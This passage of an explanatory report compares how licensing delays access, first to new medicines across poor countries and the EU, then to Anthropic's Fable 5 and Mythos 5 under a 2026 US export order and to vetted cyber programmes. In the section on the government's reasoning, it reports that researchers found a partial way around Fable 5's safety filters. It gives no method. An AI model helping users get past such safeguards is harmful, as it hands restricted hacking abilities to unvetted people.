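Regulators helped create that queue. Ahonkhai and colleagues found that regulators wanted the same information in different forms, so a company couldn't send one set of documents to all of them. They also asked for a certificate showing that a rich country had registered the product, and the certificate often arrived much later than the rest of the application. But large companies also put low-income countries last because they expected to earn little there.

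Reviews can be severely delayed where a regulator is short of staff. *An analysis of the registration of essential medicines in Namibia* reports that more than 700 applications were waiting between 2011 and 2014. About 150 new ones arrived each year, so the backlog was nearly five years' worth of applications. The country's fast track took an average of 53 days in 2012, but medicines not chosen for it stayed in the queue.

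### Price, market size and patents

In 2005, Patricia Danzon, Richard Wang and Liang Wang published a study of 85 new drugs in 25 large markets in the 1990s. Only 55% of the possible launches had taken place. The United States had 73 of the drugs and Germany 66, but Portugal had 26 and Japan only 13. The economists estimated each drug's expected price and sales in a country from those of older drugs for similar conditions. Countries with lower expected prices or smaller expected sales got fewer drugs and got them later, even after the economists adjusted for income per person.

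Many governments base what they pay for a drug on its price abroad, a practice called external reference pricing, so a low price in one country can reduce what a company earns in others. Suppose a company could sell a drug to 10,000 patients in a poor country at $1,000 each, for $10 million. A richer neighbour with 50,000 patients pays $2,000 each but would cut its price to $1,700 in response. The company would lose $15 million there, so it does better to leave the poor country out, even if approval costs nothing. Margaret Kyle's 2007 study of the 28 largest markets found that companies delayed launches in countries with price controls and were less likely to launch in other countries after entering a low-price one.

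Iain Cockburn, Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman (2016) studied 642 drugs in 76 countries from 1983 to 2002 and found that price regulation delayed launches, while longer and broader patent protection sped them up. But patents make a market more profitable by keeping out cheaper copies, so an early launch may reach only the patients who can pay.

Cancer drugs launched between 1990 and 2022 fit the same explanation. HealthDay's *Availability, Timeliness of Availability of New Cancer Drugs Vary* (2024) reports more launches in countries with higher income per person and shorter delays where cancer was more common. The researchers had no price data, according to BMJ Group's *Gap between rich and poor nations has widened over three decades* (2024), so they couldn't tell whether poor countries waited because of their incomes or because of the prices they could offer.

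All the countries in these studies required approval, so the studies can't show how quickly drugs would arrive without it. A cleaner test would use a group of countries that share one approval.

### One approval for 27 countries

The European Union (EU) provides that test. A company can apply once to the EMA, and the European Commission then authorises the medicine for all 27 member states. Submission and review lags are therefore the same across the EU, so any difference between countries must come from the availability lag.

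The *EFPIA Patients W.A.I.T. Indicator 2025 Survey* (Newton, Stoddart and colleagues, 2026) checked which of 168 new medicines authorised between 2021 and 2024 were available on 5 January 2026. Germany had 156 of them, Romania 28 and Latvia 25. The median wait after authorisation was 56 days in Germany and 1,201 in Romania. Romania's median covers only the 28 medicines that had arrived, so it understates how long patients there wait for a typical new drug.

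EFPIA, the European federation of pharmaceutical companies, publishes the survey with the data firm IQVIA, using information from national industry associations. The survey counts a medicine as available when the public insurer will pay for it, even if only for some patients. By that definition, 45% of the medicines were available in the average member state, and more than a third of those had restrictions.

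Belgium's public health insurer, NIHDI (2026), checked the industry survey's Belgian figures against its own records. It counted 87 reimbursed medicines where the survey had 82, and an average wait of 573 days instead of 552. The survey's figures therefore look sound, at least for Belgium.

NIHDI and the industry disagree about who causes the delay. EFPIA's *The root causes of unavailability of innovative medicines and delay in access* (2026) attributes it to national pricing and reimbursement systems and their effect on companies' decisions. NIHDI found that companies took an average of 196 days after authorisation to apply for reimbursement, and that more than half of the total wait was outside the authorities' control. For 36 of the 168 medicines, no company had applied. Both accounts can be right, because a company that expects a low price or a long negotiation has little reason to apply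 quickly.

Some patients can still be treated without the missing medicines. According to NIHDI, about two-thirds of those 36 medicines had at least one alternative that Belgium already paid for. The other third included treatments for rare metabolic diseases and some cancers.

EU law doesn't oblige a company to sell in every country where it has permission. EFPIA acknowledges that companies launch in richer countries first to protect their prices. Each country requires its own application in its own language. Some governments also choose to wait. Greece considers a patented medicine only after five of 11 named countries have agreed to pay for it, and Bulgaria requires a positive recommendation from Britain, France, Germany or Sweden. Germany, by contrast, lets companies set their own price at first and pays from almost the first day.

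Wealth explains only some of the ranking. Bulgaria, one of the EU's poorest members, had 46% of the medicines, while Ireland, one of the richest, had 32%. Rich countries can also be slow to decide on reimbursement. EU rules give governments 180 days, and *New systemic treatment paradigms in advanced biliary tract cancer* cites research on how often seven high-income European countries decided on new cancer drugs within that time. Germany did so for every drug, France for 51%, Norway for 6% and Belgium for 3%.

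The gaps are widest for the most expensive products. *Beyond Reimbursement Status*, a study of EU-approved gene and cell therapies, found that the share on sale ranged from 89% in the best-supplied member state to 0% in Estonia and Latvia. Patients can die because of the delays. *Disparities in access to systemic therapies for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma* cites an estimate that 67,000 patients missed treatment in the first year after the EMA approved two drugs, ipilimumab for melanoma and abiraterone for prostate cancer.

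A shared licence did not prevent these delays, but it probably reduced them. If Romania ran its own full review of every new medicine, companies would have another reason to launch there last. But when a company does not apply for EU approval, its medicine is missing from all 27 countries. CRA, a consultancy working for Germany's drug industry, found that 193 of the 526 medicines the FDA approved from 2016 to 2025, or 37%, had no EMA approval, mainly because companies had not applied.

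American pricing policy may now be making this worse. The US government wants to pay no more than comparable countries do, so a low European price could reduce a company's American revenue. EFPIA reports that 65% of the drugs the FDA approved in 2021 have European approval, compared with 36% of those it approved in 2025. Much of that difference arises because companies have had less time to apply in Europe for the recent drugs. NIHDI notes that such a policy may influence where and when companies launch, but calls its impact uncertain and does not attribute the current delays to it.

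### How reliance shortens the wait

For a medicine that international agencies will buy for poor countries, approval usually takes three steps:

1. A well-funded regulator, such as the FDA or the EMA, examines the trial results and the factory.
2. WHO decides whether to "prequalify" the product, which means confirming that it meets international standards and suits the conditions in which people will use it. Agencies such as the Global Fund, which pays for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment, require this or approval by a strict regulator.
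3. Each country's own regulator decides whether to allow it.

Reliance means that later steps use the work of earlier ones. Ahonkhai and colleagues found that WHO took a median of four months to prequalify drugs that a strict regulator had already approved, because its medicines team didn't repeat the assessment. Its vaccines team repeated much of the work and took 16 months. Reliance accounts for only part of the difference, because WHO spent nine of those 16 months waiting for makers to answer questions, and some makers had no data on how their vaccine worked alongside other vaccines that poor countries give at the same age.

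For the third step, WHO began a collaborative registration procedure for medicines in 2012. WHO shares its full assessment with national regulators, and they commit to deciding within 90 days instead of the usual one to two years. If they keep to it, a medicine that would have spent four months with WHO and 18 with a national regulator could get through both in seven months instead of 22.

Reliance saves time only after the maker applies, so a country that receives its application four years late still waits those four years. Reliance may shorten that lag indirectly by making applications cheaper. The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, says reviewing drugs jointly with other countries has encouraged companies to apply to it earlier.

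The meningitis vaccine MenAfriVac shows how quickly a product can pass through the full sequence of approvals. India licensed it in 2009 with technical help from Canada's regulator, and WHO then prequalified it. WHO gave its assessment reports to African regulators, who approved the vaccine in 2010. More than 215 million people received it, and meningitis cases fell sharply. The makers had designed it for Africa, so they had no reason to leave African countries until last.

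The EU has a separate route, EU-M4all (previously known as Article 58), for medicines intended for use outside the EU. The EMA assesses the medicine with WHO and regulators from the countries concerned, then issues a scientific opinion that those countries can rely on. According to *Navigating facilitated regulatory pathways during a disease X pandemic*, this opinion does not permit sale in the EU, whereas a similar Swiss programme does grant a Swiss licence.

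Regional groups of African countries also assess some applications jointly, and a treaty creating an African Medicines Agency took effect in 2021. The agency is meant to coordinate joint assessments across the continent, while national regulators still make the final decisions. It appointed its first director general only in 2025, so it has no record of time saved. Joint review also requires a company willing to apply. *Oxytocin quality*, a paper on a drug that stops heavy bleeding after childbirth, notes that no oxytocin product had yet been approved through the East African joint procedure.

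Cheaper generic copies usually reach poor countries later than the original drug. Before the pandemic, a generic version of a new medicine took at best three to four years from the original's first approval to win WHO prequalification, according to *Intellectual property licensing of therapeutics during the COVID-19 crisis*. A generic of the HIV drug dolutegravir took three years and four months, while one of the COVID-19 treatment nirmatrelvir/ritonavir took one year. The maker of the COVID-19 generic had a licence from the patent holder and applied within four months.

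### Lenacapavir: five months to Africa

Lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, prevents HIV infection with an injection every six months. Fortune (2025) describes its protection in trials as near-total. The FDA approved it for prevention in June 2025, and the first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia in November. According to Gilead, no new HIV medicine had previously reached sub-Saharan Africa in the same year as its American approval.

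Regulators and buyers worked in parallel to get Gilead's HIV prevention drug to Eswatini and Zambia. The EMA gave its opinion for countries outside the EU in July, and WHO prequalified the drug in October. Pharmafile's *Gilead announces first shipments of HIV prevention drug to Eswatini and Zambia* reports that, by the first shipment, South Africa and Zambia had approved the drug and Gilead had applied in eight more African countries. Eswatini is in neither group, which suggests that its doses arrived without a standard national registration.

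Money mattered at least as much as procedure. The US government's HIV programme and the Global Fund promised to supply up to two million people, and Gilead agreed to sell at no profit until generic makers could meet demand. Those commitments removed the usual commercial reasons for putting poor countries last. Few medicines have such backing, and a new diabetes or cancer drug would still have to be commercially worthwhile in each market.

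After approval, supply became the constraint. By April 2026 about 135,000 doses had reached nine African countries, according to Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*. At two doses per person a year, that is enough to protect about 67,500 people for a year, or 3% of the original target. Global Fund (2026) reported that six of the nine countries had started giving the drug. The funders have since raised the target by a million people and added 12 countries, including Haiti, Indonesia and Rwanda.

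Patent licences determine which countries can buy cheap generic copies. Gilead has allowed six generic companies to supply 120 countries, but not Brazil, where it ran part of its trials. Faster approval in Brazil would not give patients there the generic price.

### What approval keeps out

WHO estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries is substandard or fake. Some contain too little of the active ingredient to work, and others are poisonous. In 2022 WHO linked contaminated cough syrups to the deaths of 66 children in The Gambia, which had no laboratory that could test medicines. A poor family may therefore have legal, affordable access to a medicine that does not work.

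A WHO review of 26 African regulators, which Ahonkhai and colleagues cite, found weak management, few resources and a severe shortage of qualified staff. A regulator with these problems may delay good medicines for years and still fail to catch bad ones.

Generic medicines from countries such as India and China took a median of 27 months to get WHO prequalification, and manufacturers spent 16 of those months fixing problems that WHO had raised. Most applications in one sample had significant gaps in their safety or quality data. The same companies usually met international standards when they applied to sell in the United States, a more profitable market. Manufacturers evidently put less effort into applications for poor countries, so a lower standard there would probably have brought medicines sooner but also let in worse ones.

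Local review can also find problems that a rich country's regulator has no reason to consider. Ahonkhai and colleagues mention a tuberculosis treatment that African countries could not use because nobody had tested it in people with HIV, who account for many of the region's tuberculosis patients.

Strict standards don't always require slow approval. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that when the United States lowered barriers for generic drugs after 2017, more makers entered and prices fell, and the benefits outweighed some loss of innovation. It also estimates unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Both changes happened under a regulator with thousands of expert staff, which can review a product faster and still be able to judge it.

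A regulator with a dozen reviewers has to choose what to check. African regulators told Ahonkhai and colleagues that they repeated reviews partly to make sure the product reaching their country was the same one others had approved. This worry is reasonable, but rereading the trial results does little to address it. Testing samples from pharmacies and monitoring side effects would do more, and neither has to delay the first delivery.

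## Licence by nationality: two AI models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models from the San Francisco company Anthropic, that covered everyone except Americans. By contrast, a country that is slow to approve a medicine keeps it only from its own patients. The requirement lasted 18 days. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

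### From voluntary testing to a shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable AI models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate.

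Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, a week later. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including a filter that passes risky requests to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply; the law firm later sued over the order. Anthropic risked criminal charges if it refused, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal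 Charges Over AI Models*.

The dates in the table come mainly from Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The figure of around 100 organisations comes from Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could then use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary testing framework | Anthropic had released neither |
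| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public; Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign national's access | Nobody |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | Around 100 US organisations, Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Fable 5: the public, from 1 July; Mythos 5: approved US organisations at first |

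### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. A complete bypass would have given any Fable 5 user the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserved for selected partners.

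Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed no special capability. When it tried to reproduce the Amazon report's findings with other models, several less capable ones found the same software flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could match the most serious result, a demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do both. If Anthropic is right, Chinese intelligence services already had a domestic model that could do the same work.

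Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its tests covered only the bypass that Amazon had reported. The company has also said that someone will probably find a broader one eventually. The law firm Mayer Brown criticised the order's legal basis but thought the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual grounds for concern. The government reversed the order after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, so the reversal does not prove that the government's worry was baseless. The filter also stops more innocent requests during routine coding, which made Fable 5 slightly less useful when it came back.

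Anthropic objected more to the procedure than to government control. It said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

### How an export rule became a licence to use software

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign engineer in a California office can also count as an export, so a trade rule can depend on a person's nationality. The department usually publishes its controls in advance, but it can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations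 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The letter to Anthropic cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows "is-informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

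Mayer Brown found three things new in this use of the law:

- **The model itself.** Earlier rules had covered a model's weights. Commerce had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology in its own right.
- **Remote use.** Anthropic's customers never receive a copy of the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had taken the view that using cloud software in this way is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.
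- **Worldwide reach.** The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, so a Canadian nurse needed a licence as much as a Russian spy did.

In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on 18 June, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before controlling an emerging technology.

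The executive order of 2 June disclaimed mandatory licensing, but that clause only stops officials from using the order itself as a source of licensing power. Another clause preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws, and Lutnick relied on one of those laws. The order therefore did not promise developers that no licence would be required.

The lack of warning also made the licence hard to plan for. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Media UK, contrasted the licence with export controls on semiconductors, which generally set out restrictions in advance so businesses can arrange their contracts around them.

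### Why Americans lost access too

A company can usually estimate which country a user is in from their internet connection, but not which passport they hold. A filter based on location would misclassify both a French engineer in Texas and a Texan in France. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the resulting shutdown affected even the NSA, which Nextgov reports had been using the latest version of Mythos. The NSA's director was to decide which models needed testing.

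Users were treated equally only because Anthropic could not check everyone's nationality. If it could have, Americans would have kept both models and nearly everyone else would have lost them. The United States has about 4% of the world's population and would have had nearly all the access, a ratio of about 25 on the measure applied earlier to Alta and Brea. No other licence in this report concentrates access nearly as much. Companies may be better prepared to check nationality next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls for doing so.

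During those 18 days, most people had adequate substitutes. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, Anthropic's other models stayed online, and competitors offered similar ones. Cyber defenders had fewer alternatives to Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered defenders in partner countries as well as foreign staff at US companies.

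### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the order (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)) and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

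Legion's word "existential" is hard to accept, since the company could have used the model for at most three days. Its better point was that an American business could lose a tool because of where its employees were born. If Anthropic had been able to enforce a nationality rule, Legion would have had to keep its Canadian developers away from the model, replace them or apply for permission. A large firm could move the work to American staff, but a small one might have nobody else to do it.

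The court never ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the case once the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore still argue that remote use of an AI model is an export.

### Who got back in, and when

The order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview, the older version that Anthropic had given to early testers from April, so some organisations kept partial access. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, confirmed that they had kept Mythos Preview.

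On 26 June, Lutnick eased the rule for Mythos 5 by exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees. Access then depended more on employer than on nationality, so a German engineer at an approved American bank could use the model when an American at an unapproved bank could not. About 200 organisations had been in Anthropic's programme, and roughly half of them, including some in the United States, were not exempted.

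The table shows when four groups had access after the order.

| Who | Model | Access | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 100 US organisations | Mythos 5 | Approved 26 June | 14 |
| The public, worldwide | Fable 5 | 1 July | 19 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5 | By some point in July | 19 to 49 |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 | Confirmed 10 September | 90 |

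The British institute tests advanced models for the UK government and was evaluating Anthropic's when the order cut off its access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the institute ran hacking tests on Mythos 5 in July, so it must have regained access by then. The model history on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that US organisations regained access but gives no date for partners abroad.

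Constantin's report describes ENISA as cut off, but the agency may not have started using Mythos. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to give the agency access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the two sides spent months negotiating the nature and scope of that access. The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (Newman (2026), *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

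The licence rule was in force for only 18 of the 90 days ENISA waited. Negotiations had begun before the order and continued long after it ended, so much of the wait probably had other causes. Washington may still have influenced the delay informally, since Anthropic said on 30 June that it was coordinating with the government to readmit domestic and international partners. ENISA had a substitute, because OpenAI had already given it access to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

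Access became unequal again with the next version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says Anthropic left the British institute out of pre-release testing but included similar US organisations. ENISA did not get the model either. Commerce had lifted its order two months earlier, so the June licence cannot directly explain this exclusion.

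For ordinary customers, price replaced the licence as the limit on access to Fable 5. Subscribers to several paid plans could use it within their normal allowance until 7 July, and then had to buy extra credits.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced a softer form of control in the same month, when two White House offices asked it to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, before release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request by the US government to an American AI company.

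On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts this with the order that had left Anthropic no choice. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because although OpenAI could legally have refused, it had just watched the government take a competitor's best models offline.

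The restriction covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the cheapest. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the middle version, Terra, performed about as well as its existing GPT-5.5 at half the price. Restricting Terra therefore delayed a price cut on abilities the public could already buy, a delay that matters most to customers with small budgets. Officials had some reason to restrict Terra, since OpenAI also reported that all three versions had improved at hacking tasks.

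OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step towards a general release within weeks, but said this kind of government process should not become the default. It objected partly because it said the process kept the best tools from defenders and "global partners who need them".

### What has replaced the letters

A regular process now exists, but the public cannot read its rules. On 4 August the White House presented the framework Trump had ordered in June to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other large companies, and they agreed to it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and that developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

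The government had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition from the left and right has asked for its release, and Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the large companies that have seen it. A small developer can't prepare for a test whose threshold it doesn't know. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

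Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid a month's delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. This is the reassurance effect described earlier, except that these developers have no clear way to earn the approval.

The framework reduces the need for another sudden order, but Commerce could still issue one because it keeps the powers it claimed in June. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know in advance which models needed a licence. Such a rule could still exclude people by nationality.

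A 30-day review before release, like a single licence for the developer, delays customers everywhere equally. The larger risk to access abroad comes afterwards, because the June executive order lets developers work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get a model early. When officials approved partners for Mythos 5 that month, Anthropic described those it could readmit as US organisations.

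## Vetting of users: restricted AI models

Although the June order has been lifted, most people still can't use the strongest hacking abilities of the leading AI models, because developers reserve them for vetted users. A developer's own checks work much like a licence for the customer, and each security firm or researcher must pass them separately.

### One model in two forms

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, share an underlying model, as the June versions did. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos requires approval.

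The difference comes from Fable's filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers. When Anthropic introduced the pair in June, these classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. Flagged requests went to the older Opus 4.8.

The two forms perform equally well for most work. Anthropic published results for version 5.2 on 14 tests and reported one score for both forms on ten of them. The table shows one of those ten and the four where their scores differ.

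| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | Same |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Cybersecurity (CyScenarioBench) | Not given | 76.3% |
| Finding known software flaws again (CVE Rediscovery) | Not given | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | Not given | 85.1% |

Nobody outside the company can calculate the gap on the last three tests without Fable's scores, but results for version 5 suggest that it is large. In June, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests when the classifiers refused requests outright. The Decoder reported that Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, another hacking test, and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. A Fable user whose request went to Opus 4.8 therefore got a much weaker model, which also had its own cyber safeguards.

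Anthropic's early data showed that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. An average this low is possible even if the safeguards severely affect some users. If one customer in 50 were a biologist or security tester whose every session triggered a classifier, these customers would account for only 2% of sessions, but all of them would have lost the abilities they were paying for.

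Approval lifts only one set of safeguards. A security team in the Cyber Verification Program is still subject to the biology filters, and Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. A university hospital that wanted both kinds of access would have to apply to both programs.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Users can still ask for code reviews, fixes for known flaws and help sorting security alerts. They are likely to be blocked if they try to prove that a flaw is exploitable or to run a penetration test, which is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. A small business checking its own code is therefore less affected than a professional tester.

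### From 50 partners to 200

Anthropic picked the first Mythos users in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which aimed to give organisations that maintain critical software a head start on attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also mentions more than 40 other, unnamed organisations. Anthropic promises participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

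Organisations that Anthropic had not chosen spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Lobbying favours organisations that are well known or already have a contact at the company.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. It did not name the countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 that the Financial Times had identified: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The World Bank classes all of them as high-income except India, which is lower-middle-income. None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, although at least two countries remain unnamed.

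Thirteen of the 14 countries (93%) are high-income, and high-income countries have about 17% of the world's population. If the new partners were spread evenly across the 14 countries, high-income countries' share of access would be about 5.5 times their share of population. The true ratio depends on how many partners each country has, which Anthropic has not published. Including the American launch partners would raise the ratio.

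India makes it harder to judge how concentrated access is, because it has more people than the other 13 countries combined. Business Today reported that organisations due to get access there included Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and CERT-In, the national agency that handles cyber incidents. A national agency can help many organisations that have no access themselves, but it can't scan every Indian company's code.

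Anthropic's criteria for choosing partners explain some of this pattern. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A power company in a country of five million could not reach that number through its own customers. The number was not a strict cut-off, since New Zealand is about that size and was on the list. But it favours software firms with customers around the world, and most of those firms are in rich countries.

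The same choice also benefited people beyond the partners. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video tool built into a great many programs. The maintainers fixed both, so anyone in any country who installs the updates is protected. By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

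Fixes to shared software don't protect software that an organisation writes for itself. A Kenyan bank gets the repaired version of OpenBSD, but nobody in the programme is checking its payment system. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand of them.

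### Who can apply now

On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to applications by merging Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had lifted some safeguards on its weaker Opus and Sonnet models. The new programme has three tiers. The table follows the early December version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight software |
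| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Subscription needed | Any paid plan or the API | Enterprise plan or the API | Enterprise plan or the API |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Applicants for the Defense tier don't need a professional certificate. An individual needs a paid account, a government-issued photo ID, a phone for a possible live selfie, and a description of their security work. An organisation must also give its registration number and confirm that it has basic controls on who can log in. The required controls become stricter on 15 December.

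The Red Team tier allows work that looks much more like a criminal's, and Anthropic asks for more proof:

- A company's in-house testing team must show that the company takes security seriously. It can do so with the cybersecurity section of an annual report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II audit report, or a bug bounty scheme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. It must also show the team's skill through certified testers, published work or a past test report.
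- A security testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws.
- A smaller testing firm with no such credential can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers, and can supply a document or reference from a client job in the past 12 months.

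The route for smaller firms makes it easier to qualify, and earning a CVE credit may take no money, only the work of finding a flaw. But only firms that sell testing can use this route. A ten-person software company that wants to attack its own product must meet the same standard as a bank's in-house team, unless it runs critical infrastructure and can use a legal security duty in place of the certificate. Anthropic advises organisations that rely on outside testers to let the testing firm apply.

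A testing firm's initial approval covers only work on its own systems. To use the model for clients, the firm must apply again for each service it offers. The target for each decision is about a week. Nearly all of a testing firm's work is for clients, so its tier is of little commercial use until it has the extra approval.

Evidence for vetting is easier to provide in some countries than in others. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A firm in a country with a searchable online company register can send a link, while an equally honest firm elsewhere may have to find and upload dated documents.

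A firm with perfect documents can still be refused access because of where it operates. In October, Anthropic listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including its legal and regulatory environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use or compel the organisation to hand over access. The list names no countries. These concerns are sensible, since a firm can't refuse its own government's secret police, but an honest firm can do little about them.

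For the Specialized tier, Anthropic reviews every application in depth together with the US government. A Brazilian or Polish grid operator that wants this tier needs a favourable review involving a foreign government, although no export rule requires one. Existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic picked between April and June, moved into the tier without a new review for current models. Nearly all of them are from rich countries, if the press list is representative. New applicants must wait for a review that has no target time. Anthropic says that most infrastructure operators need only the Defense tier, which limits the effect of these barriers, and that it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the US and abroad.

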